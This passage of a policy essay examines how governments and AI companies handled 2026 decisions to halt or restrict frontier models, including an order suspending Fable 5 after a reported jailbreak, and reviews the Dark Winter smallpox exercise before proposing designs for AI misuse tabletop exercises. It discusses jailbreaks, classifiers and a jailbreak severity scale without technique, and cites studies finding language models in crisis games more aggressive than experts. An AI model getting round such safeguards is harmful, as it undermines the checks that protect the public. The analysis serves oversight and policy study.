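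If those tests are right, the jailbreak would have given an attacker almost nothing that another model couldn't, and the order averted very little harm from that technique. But one successful jailbreak might indicate that others exist. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A government that gave this possibility enough weight could favour a halt even though the reported case was trivial.

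Anthropic also used a different baseline here than it uses for biology. In June it compared Fable 5 with other 2026 models, whereas the Mythos Preview system card measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. Both choices are defensible, but companies can choose their own baselines, and a current one favours the model being tested, as it did with Beam.

Outsiders had little chance to weigh the government's evidence. Anthropic had received only a verbal account of the evidence on the day of the order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked for the factual basis and technical evaluation behind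 the order. The government may have had secret intelligence that supported the order, but it may also have acted for other reasons. Earlier in the year, it had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Reports conflict on whether the government supported the release of Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Axios, as quoted by 9to5Mac, reported that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Different agencies may have taken different views.

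The legal basis was also uncertain, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Export control experts told Reuters that people normally use AI models over the internet, a use the export rules do not cover. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person in the world.

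The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

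The halt hurt security as well as business, because the partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four measures are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models (in other words, uplift); how many kinds of attack it allows; how much work it takes to use; and how easily others could obtain it. A government and a company using such a scale might still disagree about a halt, but they would know which measurement they disagreed about.

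Anthropic complied with the order, and said that a government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process set out in law. The United States has no such process for AI models, and President Trump had explicitly declined to create one in Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier. The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. It also requires officials to develop a secret test of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to be covered by the scheme.

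### A request to OpenAI, and an accord

The government next intervened in late June, more mildly, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

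OpenAI agreed, although its own tests had placed the main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but had not produced a working one. CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

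A source told Axios that the government had approved OpenAI's release. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denies this and says decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI could hardly have ignored the White House's request, which came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

Ten weeks after the limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not rated Critical, the company broadly released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical. The less capable model therefore had the more restricted launch. Safeguards and testing had changed over the summer, and the politics may have changed too, so the capability rating alone does not predict what a company or government will do.

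On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will presumably check compliance with them. An auditor could still improve on the situation in June, when the main evidence about Fable 5's jailbreak came from the company that wanted to resume selling the model.

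### Do real decisions come in degrees?

In the real cases, decision-makers mostly looked for something between halting a model and continuing. Exercises may force players to choose one or the other.

| Decision | Who could use the model | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | All customers, with filters | Open-ended |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Customers, with filters | Open-ended |
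| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | More than 50 organisations | Nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No customers | Two weeks for the first US users of Mythos 5, nearly three for Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Partners approved by the government | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | General users, with filters; a smaller group for advanced cyber work | Open-ended |

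The first half of the idea is less accurate. NTI's players could choose from several partial measures, and their favourite was managed access, which closely resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access, depending on their work. Some of what the FlowGPT officials asked for has also happened. Software maintainers have received targeted warnings, Anthropic has promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks, and CAISI ran tests in June and July. These similarities don't show that anyone followed the exercises' advice, because people who work on the same problem often arrive at the same ideas.

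The June order differed most from the exercises in its treatment of other countries. NTI's participants wanted an international forum, and the FlowGPT officials discussed how widely to share intelligence with allies, but the June order cut off both allies and adversaries.

The table is also limited as evidence. Its six decisions concern models from two companies that watch each other closely and deal with the same government, so the decisions are far from independent. It also omits any model that a company quietly abandoned. If developers announce their restricted releases but not the models they never release, partial measures will look more common than they are.

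Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer filters and tiers, which let them keep selling, and that reason is stronger while their competitors are selling too. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public by the time of the June order. Its shares were trading by November, and they fell below their initial price for the first time on the day of Axios's story about staff doubts. This commercial pressure makes the companies' choices weak evidence about which measure was best. It doesn't make the safeguards a sham, because partial measures can have high expected value under doubt even for someone with nothing to sell.

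Also, none of the six decisions followed a mass-casualty attack like the one in NTI's scenario. A company whose model had contributed to even a much smaller disaster might switch it off within an hour, regardless of the tiers in its framework.

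## What did the Dark Winter smallpox exercise state as fact, and what followed?

Dark Winter was a tabletop exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, held at Andrews Air Force Base on 22 and 23 June 2001. Its players included a former senator, a former director of the CIA and a serving governor. They heard that a single smallpox patient had historically infected 13 to 20 other people. Epidemiologists dispute that number, and most of their estimates are much lower. Eighteen months later the US government announced a smallpox vaccination programme, for which some writers partly credit the exercise.

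### Two weeks of smallpox in two days

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. The World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980, so a new outbreak would almost certainly mean that someone had released the virus. The United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972.

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, 2002) describes the exercise, which two of its authors helped design. The 12 players, all current or former senior officials, acted as members of the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The organisers worked the players' decisions into the story where they could.

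The scenario assumed that attackers had infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). It also assumed that about 20% of Americans were still immune and that the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Each of the three turns was a council meeting:

- *9 December 2002.* Oklahoma has 20 confirmed cases. The players decide to vaccinate patients' contacts and key workers, and reserve some doses for the armed forces.
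- *15 December.* There are 2,000 cases and 300 deaths, and 1.25 million doses remain. The players order emergency vaccine production and accept doses from Russia.
- *22 December.* There are 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The vaccine has run out, and no more will arrive for at least four weeks.

### The number in the briefing

The exercise's script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), contains the information players received. A slide in the first turn gives only one estimate of how far smallpox spreads: "Historically: single case infected 13 – 20 others". According to the next line, few people are now immune, and travel and city life encourage spread. A player could reasonably conclude that the modern figure would be higher.

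The designers used a lower number, assuming that each patient would infect ten others. They drew this figure from 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. Barrett (2006) notes in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* that the players did not know about this assumption.

In the last turn, players saw a chart in which cases rose tenfold with each generation of spread, from 3,000 to 3 million by early February, with a million deaths. The script labels the numbers "highly speculative", and CIDRAP News describes the 3 million as a worst case in which no new vaccine arrived and broad containment measures failed. But players couldn't tell from the word "speculative" which assumption was doubtful, or whether the true figure was likely to be higher or lower.

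### What epidemiologists estimated

Two important estimates appeared in late 2001, too late for the designers to use. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated that each patient infected 4 to 6 people on average, but 10 to 12 early in an outbreak. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports that they thought figures of 10 to 20 came from unusual outbreaks and figures near 2 did not account for how many people had been immune.

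In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) assumed that each infectious person would infect an average of three others. Most of the team worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. A critical opinion column from Fox News quotes their conclusion that an average above two "cannot be demonstrated reliably".

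Later work did not settle how many people a smallpox case infects. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. The median number of people infected by the first cases was 2, with a range of 0 to 38. *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* used 6.87, from an earlier estimate with a range of 4.52 to 10.1.

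Some of this disagreement comes from differences in immunity. A patient who would infect six people in a population with no immunity would infect only two if two thirds of those people were immune. The median of 2 in post-war Europe, where many people had been vaccinated, could therefore correspond to a considerably higher number in the America of 2001. If 80% of people could catch the disease, as the designers assumed, Gani and Leach's 4 to 6 becomes about 3 to 5, which is still well below ten.

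The designers' figure is easier to defend for the start of an outbreak, before anyone has recognised the disease, but they kept using it after that point. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* analyses European outbreaks from the same years, 1958 to 1973. People who caught smallpox locally infected about 75% fewer people on average than those who brought it from abroad, a difference the paper attributes to quarantine and other controls. Two years before the exercise, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had noted that, where smallpox was not endemic, it spread mainly to close family, even when many people were unvaccinated.

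### Three generations of spread

If each patient infects R others, the number of new cases in generation n is:

new cases = 3,000 × Rⁿ

The table starts from the exercise's 3,000 first cases. Its last row uses the designers' rate of ten new infections per case for the first generation of spread, then applies the 75% reduction seen in Europe.

| People infected by each patient | First generation of spread | Second | Third |
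|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout (Dark Winter) | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 throughout (the middle of Gani and Leach's range) | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 throughout (Meltzer and colleagues) | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 at first, then 2.5 | 30,000 | 75,000 | 187,500 |

A transmission rate of ten is a little over three times a rate of three, but after three generations it produces 37 times as many cases. Keeping the rate at ten, instead of letting it fall once the authorities respond, by itself raises the number of cases sixteenfold. Players who did the same calculation with the rates of 13 to 20 in their briefing would have reached between 6.6 million and 24 million cases.

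Even if each patient infects only three others, the outbreak is still a disaster, with 81,000 new cases in the third generation and the number still growing. But the response looks more manageable. The script assumes 100 contacts per patient, so health workers would have to trace 900,000 contacts of the 9,000 second-wave patients, rather than 3 million contacts of 30,000 patients.

A model that includes a response is also sensitive to this number. Meltzer and colleagues started with 100 infected people and a combined programme of quarantine and vaccination. They calculated 4,200 cases at a rate of three with the programme beginning on day 30, but only 1,548 at a rate of two, even though the programme began on day 45. The vaccine required fell from about 9 million doses to 3.3 million.

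### The critics and the organisers' reply

Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons, puts the historical average at three new infections per case. He argues that inflated rates make an outbreak nearly impossible to contain, so the exercise ends in disaster whatever the players do. The script partly supports this. By 15 December the fictional government had used more than 10 million doses, yet the projected second wave was exactly ten times the size of the first. The designers may have meant ten to include the effect of some controls, since European authorities had also vaccinated contacts. Even so, players could not tell from the projection what their decisions had achieved.

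Barrett, an anthropologist, objects more to what the briefings left out. They emphasised the worst case and gave no prominence to the outbreaks that officials had contained quickly. The largest outbreak behind the designers' figure was in Yugoslavia in 1972, when a returning pilgrim started a chain of 174 infections. He is thought to have infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household. Kosovo, a poor region with few clinics and many unvaccinated people, had 71% of the cases. A single average does not show how erratic the spread was or how much it depended on local health care.

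The organisers reply that the exercise tested decisions. CIDRAP News quotes them as saying that their assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". Their web page, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, now carries a notice that the modelling inputs were fictional, but it also says that European data indicated that one person could infect 10 to 20 others.

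This is a good defence of several of the exercise's lessons. Three thousand smallpox patients in three cities would strain hospitals even if none of them infected anyone else. The quarrel between Keating and the federal players over who could close a state's borders did not depend on a transmission rate of ten. The defence is weaker for the lesson about vaccine, because the number of doses a country needs depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads.

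It also covers only what the designers intended. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the scenario rested on "established scientific knowledge" of the virus. NTI's report later similarly called its own pandemic scenario plausible.

The organisers used very different numbers in their next smallpox exercise, Atlantic Storm, in January 2005. By then they had moved to the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). UPMC Center for Biosecurity's *Assumptions* (2005) gives a rate of three new infections per patient in the first generation and 0.25 in the next. The Center for Health Security (2022) explains that the lower rate allowed for vaccination and other disease control. With 3,000 first cases, the two rates would give 9,000 new cases and then 2,250. Leitenberg calls the change a major correction, and says that a member of the group was still defending a rate of ten in the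 spring of 2004.

### What the players heard about the attackers

The script also claimed, on a slide in the first turn, that anyone who had the virus would face "no major technical problems" in growing and spreading it. In the second turn, a memo to the attorney general and the FBI director said that producing such a weapon would be far beyond the abilities of any known terrorist group, and that a state was probably behind the attack.

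Both statements could be true if the attacker was a state. But the memo went to two players, and anyone who saw only the slide might have thought that a stolen sample was enough. *Smallpox* (O'Toole, 1999), an earlier scenario, was clearer, stating that only terrorists with a rogue state's resources could obtain and use the virus. A former head of a Western biodefence laboratory told Leitenberg that experienced microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would take five years to grow smallpox in cell culture.

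The organisers presented a disputed rate of spread as history, but they were more careful about who had carried out the attack and left that question open for discussion. In the last turn an Iraqi defector blamed Iraq, and the players read in a memo that the claim was highly credible but that no forensic evidence supported it. In another memo, the organisers asked the players how certain they needed to be before naming a culprit.

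### The vaccination programme

On 13 December 2002 the White House announced that it would vaccinate half a million military personnel and then half a million health workers who volunteered. According to Scientific American, the full plan was to vaccinate 10.5 million people in phases.

The civilian programme ended in June 2003 after reaching 38,257 health workers, less than 8% of the half-million target. Several hospitals refused to take part because the vaccine contained a live virus and they doubted that an attack was likely. The CDC reported more than 50 cases of heart complications. The Institute of Medicine reviewed the programme in 2005 and found that the government had not adequately explained the reasons for it.

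Some evidence suggests that Dark Winter had an influence. Nunn testified about it to Congress in July 2001. Scientific American reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited it repeatedly and that the vaccination plan was partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models. Barrett makes a stronger claim, that the players' briefings to the vice-president and the national security adviser brought support for a vaccination campaign. His only source is the website SourceWatch, which is weak evidence for a claim about private meetings.

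The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed are much more obvious causes. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* calls them the "twin focusing events" of American policy in this period, and *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development* links the military's renewed concern about smallpox to both. Lane and Summer write in *Smallpox as a Weapon for Bioterrorism* that the possibility of a smallpox attack motivated President Bush's call for vaccination, and that the country rebuilt its vaccine supplies after September 11.

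The exercise's script mentions the CDC's contract for 40 million vaccine doses, so that order came before the exercise. By March 2002 the manufacturer was under contract for 209 million. The increase followed both Dark Winter and the attacks, so the orders don't show how much of it was due to either.

The exercise might help to explain why officials chose smallpox even though the letters contained anthrax, but O'Toole's 1999 scenario and the CDC's order show that experts and officials were already worried about smallpox. It is also unclear whether the figure of ten affected the decision, because lower estimates had been published a year before the White House announced the programme.

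Dark Winter probably made smallpox more vivid to some government advisers, but none of this evidence shows that the vaccination programme would have been smaller, later or absent without the exercise.

Dark Winter was poor evidence for vaccinating people in advance. That decision depends above all on how likely an attack is, and an exercise that scripts an attack can't show how likely one is. The hospitals that refused to take part in the vaccination program asked about that likelihood.

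## How can an exercise include the dispute about the evidence?

Organisers can give players conflicting briefings, state a probability that the model has the capability, or wait until the end to reveal whether it does. These designs take extra time or groups, and some exercises don't need them. An organiser who only wants to test a company's emergency plan can reasonably state the capability as fact.

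### When stating it as fact makes sense

The main argument against including the dispute is lack of time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that RAND kept its format short so that it could run the exercise with many different audiences. In two hours, 10 to 16 people have to understand a crisis, discuss it twice and agree on advice to the president. One biologist who doubts that the virus could exist might use up most of the session.

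Some exercises also don't need to include the dispute. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour session in which the agency and private companies worked out how to share information after an attack involving an AI-enabled system. They could do that without knowing how much AI had helped anyone. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Tabletop Exercise Program Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators to compare what players discuss with the plans they already have. A response plan applies only after an incident, so an exercise that tests one can take the incident as given.

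One can tell whether stipulation is safe by asking whether the finding would still hold if the model gave no uplift. If a company's staff don't know which agency to call, that is a problem whether or not the model is dangerous. But the findings that players would withdraw the model, or that governments should restrict such models, might not hold.

Stipulation therefore suits exercises about contacts, legal powers, backup systems and who is responsible for what. It doesn't suit exercises about whether to halt, disclose or intervene on mixed evidence, because the inject has already settled the hardest question. The FlowGPT officials complained of losing time to a debate about what they were facing, but the debate showed they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis. An inject declaring a national crisis would have saved that time, but it would also have hidden the lack of a threshold.

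### Ways to leave the question open

The easiest change is to ask each player to write down the probability of real uplift and a decision before anyone speaks, which takes about five minutes. Suppose two players both oppose a halt, but one puts the chance of real uplift at 10% and the other at 60%. New evidence might change the first player's mind, while the second evidently thinks a halt would do too much harm. A show of hands would not distinguish them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a precedent in Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, in which teams commit to their actions before learning what the others chose. People may defend an answer because they wrote it down, so organisers should keep the forms private.

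Organisers can also replace the single expert briefing with two experts who disagree. This takes perhaps ten more minutes and requires a second briefer, but it lets organisers see which evidence persuades players and what they ask about. Players may side with the better speaker, so the experts should swap positions between sessions. The balance between the two cases should also reflect the balance of the real evidence. An evenly balanced debate over whether AI models know any biology, for example, would mislead players as badly as a false confirmation.

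A more realistic version gives the company one briefing and the government another. Organisers would have to announce this, because HSEEP's template assures players that they will all receive information at the same time. Wargames often withhold information from players. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a five-turn game about NATO and the Arctic in which the human players and an AI-powered adversary all had deliberately incomplete information.

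To find the probability at which players would act, organisers can tell different groups different probabilities, such as 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. If groups tend to halt at 80% but not at 50%, the threshold probably lies between the two. This design needs many groups because a single group's decision reveals little. Players also don't have to judge the evidence themselves, so the exercise can't show whether they would judge it well.

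Evidence can also change between turns. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic tabletop, where the scenario stays constant, from a more advanced one, where pre-scripted messages alter it. NTI's exercise and Robot Insurgency were both of the advanced type, and in both, turn 2 confirmed what players had been led to suspect in turn 1. Regular players may learn to treat early doubt as a hint of what is coming. To prevent this, organisers need to write two versions of turn 2, one that confirms the suspicion and one that discredits the evidence, and use the second in some sessions. They can then see whether players lift a halt as readily as they impose one.

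Players can also request more evidence, which uses up part of a budget or days of game time while the attacks continue. Their choices show how much they value information and whether the results change their decisions. Organisers have to prepare the results and set each test's error rate in advance. Otherwise, facilitators will be tempted to invent whichever result makes the better story.

In the most demanding design, the organisers draw lots before the session to decide whether the model gives real uplift, and they reveal the answer at the end. Because the answer is "no uplift" in some sessions, they can count both needless halts and missed dangers, which no exercise with a confirmed capability can do. Some players will feel that they spent an afternoon on a false alarm. Players also need to know from the start that either answer is possible, because CISA's standard briefing promises them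 no trick questions. Ideally the facilitator doesn't know the answer either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators who helped design their game steered its stories in particular directions, sometimes unintentionally.

### A cyber scenario in two turns

An organiser can combine most of these designs in one session. Suppose that 12 players again run the company that makes Larch. Before the players arrive, the organiser draws lots to decide what effect withdrawing Larch would have. In half of the sessions, it would at least halve the number of successful attacks over the next month. In the other half, it would make almost no difference, because attackers would do as well with a free model. The players know that either may be true, but they don't know the odds.

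> It is Day 1. Criminals have locked the computers of nine water companies in ten days. Account records show that they used Larch in at least six of the attacks. A security firm tells you that no gang has ever worked this fast, and that this one could not keep up the pace without Larch. Your own security team tells you that all six attacks used well-known weaknesses. It has repeated four of the attacks with a free model that anyone can download.

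The inject reasonably states as fact that the criminals used Larch. A white paper from the Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that policymakers can now assume attackers use AI for most purposes, and that the more important questions are how much capability AI adds and what effects that has.

Each player privately answers two questions. How likely is it that withdrawing Larch today would at least halve the number of successful attacks over the next month? Should the company leave Larch as it is, restrict it or withdraw it? The first question is better than "Is Larch dangerous?" because it has a definite answer that the organisers know.

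The group then discusses what to do and whom to tell. It can also order a test in which engineers try to repeat all the attacks with the free model. The test takes two days, during which the gang will probably hit about two more companies. The players learn that it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If p is a player's probability before the test, a result in favour of real uplift should change it to:

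0.8p ÷ [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

A player who started at 50% should move to 80% after that result, or to 20% after the opposite one. A player who started at 30% should move to about 63% or 10%. Organisers can compare these figures with what players write on their next form to see whether the players overreact to a test or ignore it.

Turn 2 opens a week later, with one of two endings:

> Day 8. The gang has had no access to Larch since day 3 at the latest. Police expect other gangs to copy its methods.
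>
> *If Larch mattered:* Since day 3, the gang has attacked 12 more water companies and failed every time.
>
> *If Larch did not matter:* Since day 3, the gang has locked the computers of four more water companies, using a free model.

Players fill in the form again, discuss the news and make a final decision. If a group withdrew Larch in turn 1 and keeps it offline after the second ending, its members may doubt the new evidence or find it harder to reverse a decision than to make one. The evaluators' notes should help show which. In its handbook, CISA already asks evaluators to record who made each decision, what triggered it and how the players reached it.

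The session fits into two hours, with 10 minutes for the introduction, 50 for turn 1, 40 for turn 2 and 20 for revealing the truth and discussing it. The briefings and forms would take perhaps 20 minutes that players could otherwise spend on the response.

### Agreeing on a trigger beforehand

Players can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. Raj Panjabi describes a real case in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). In 2023 the Situation Room told him that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. If a pandemic was starting, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

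Panjabi told him to wait. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. His team worked with health officials to obtain data from nearby emergency rooms and compared it with earlier years. Cases were not unexpectedly high, so there was no need to alert the president. Panjabi thinks the trigger protected them from dismissing a real emergency as well as from escalating a false one.

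He wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three triggers, each with an action:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators test models before release, instead of relying on companies' voluntary disclosures |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
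| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA companies, by laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and for benchtop DNA synthesisers |

These triggers concern the step from computer to laboratory work, where the evidence on uplift is weakest. A model answering a dangerous question would not set off any of them. They are harder to apply than the bird flu trigger because emergency rooms count patients, but nobody routinely measures how much experience a laboratory task requires.

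Experts already disagree about which thresholds AI has passed. According to Panjabi, Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed several this year, including one for bio-attack capability. Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but says nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen. Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". These statements may not conflict, since the speakers may have different thresholds in mind.

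An exercise could test whether people interpret "substantially" in the third trigger the same way. Organisers would give several groups the results of Active Site's trial, in which beginners with AI did somewhat better at growing cells but no better at completing the core tasks, and ask whether the trigger had been met. If the groups split evenly, "substantially" would need a numerical definition.

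Players would probably discover a different problem with the second trigger. Suppose a DNA company reports a suspicious order and the players ask whether AI designed the sequence. Without a watermark or some other record, the facilitator may have to answer that nobody can tell. The action Panjabi pairs with this trigger has to come first, or the trigger may be impossible to observe.

To test whether triggers improve decisions, organisers could have half the groups agree on a trigger before the crisis starts and give the other half none. If the scenario has a hidden truth, they could compare how often each half halted needlessly, how often it missed a real danger and how long it took to decide.

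### How many groups a fair test needs

Suppose that 80% of groups would halt when an inject confirms the capability, but only 50% when the evidence is in dispute. The formula used earlier for laboratory trials gives the number of groups that would need to hear each version:

n = 7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The organisers would therefore need about 72 groups, or between 720 and 1,152 people at RAND's usual group size. Each group counts as one observation because its members persuade one another and reach one decision. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 80% to 65%, would require about 135 groups per version by the same formula.

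Published series are far smaller. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six. Robot Insurgency had four, FlowGPT three and NTI's exercise one. If RAND had given each version of an inject to five of the ten Viral Uplift groups, a real fall from 80% to 50% would have produced a statistically significant result only about 7% of the time.

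RAND did not design these series for such a test, and Smith and colleagues put off looking for trends until a scenario has had enough runs. RAND says it has now run hundreds of simulations, so 72 is possible, but all 72 would have to use the same scenario. Organisers would also have to stop improving the scenario once the test began, assign groups at random and keep complete records. Intelligence Rising's facilitators ran 43 games in nearly four years, and at that pace 72 games would take more than six years. They filled in the documentation form for only 17 of the 43.

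A design that needs fewer players uses the private forms. Each player opens an envelope containing either the confirmed or the disputed inject and answers alone. The facilitator then gives everyone the same version, and the discussion begins. Because the players answer before they can influence one another, each person counts as a separate observation, so 72 players in six groups would be enough. With the 119 people who played Viral Uplift, the test would have had about a 95% chance of detecting the fall. However, it would measure first reactions, and a group might decide differently after an hour of argument.

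### Surveys and language-model players

Organisers can also replace the exercise with a vignette, a short written scenario that ends in a decision. The versions of a good vignette differ in only one thing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) applies this principle to language models. It fixes nine rounds of an escalating crisis and has the model choose only the tenth action. Only the language of the prompt varies, so differences in that action can't come from the model's earlier choices. A vignette about AI misuse could likewise keep the attack, the victims and the options the same, and change only the paragraph about the evidence.

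Hundreds of officials could each answer such a vignette in ten minutes, but they would have nobody to argue with and would probably be less attentive than players. Vignettes are best for finding out which differences in wording matter, so that organisers can devote their few full sessions to those.

Language models could play the whole exercise thousands of times at little cost, but they are poor substitutes for people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier studies. In one simulated conflict between the United States and China, models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. In another study, rewording the prompt or running it again changed the models' decisions.

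Models also differ from one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of seven models on 400 geopolitical scenarios, which found substantial variation. An effect that appears in one model may therefore be absent in another, and is even less certain to appear among cabinet members. Ten thousand runs of one model would give a very precise estimate of its behavior, but not of how officials behave. Language models are more useful for rehearsing the exercise, because if they read "enabled" in two different ways, some of the human players probably will too.

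### What the after-action report should state

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* says that an after-action report generally includes an overview of the exercise, an analysis of the capabilities of the players' organisations, and a list of corrective actions. Those three items don't include a statement of which facts the organisers assumed.

An exercise's premise can end up reported as a finding. The second finding of Severance and colleagues is that AI is eroding barriers to making biological weapons. The scenario had already assumed this, so readers can't tell how much of the players' agreement came from evidence they already knew and how much came from the story.

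Other reports follow parts of a better practice. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience* identifies some questions its exercise was not designed to answer. Smith and colleagues give the number of runs, describe who was in each group, and disclose that they changed the scenario between runs.

A report on an AI misuse exercise should also include:

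- the exact wording of every capability inject, and which of the five claims it settled;
- the evidence behind each claim, with its date and the model version, and a plain statement wherever the scenario went beyond that evidence;
- what players heard about any doubt, and the hidden truth if there was one;
- players' private probabilities and decisions, before and after discussion, without names;
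- which recommendations came from players, which came from the organisers, and which would no longer hold if the model gave no uplift.

Most of this fits in a short box near the front. For a single session of the Larch exercise, it might read:

> We assumed that criminals used Larch, and we invented the number of attacks. Players heard two conflicting accounts of whether the criminals needed it. Before the session, we drew lots to decide whether they did, and the result was that they did not. The group withdrew Larch in turn 1 and restored it in turn 2. One session cannot show how other groups would decide, and this exercise provides no evidence of what a real model can do.
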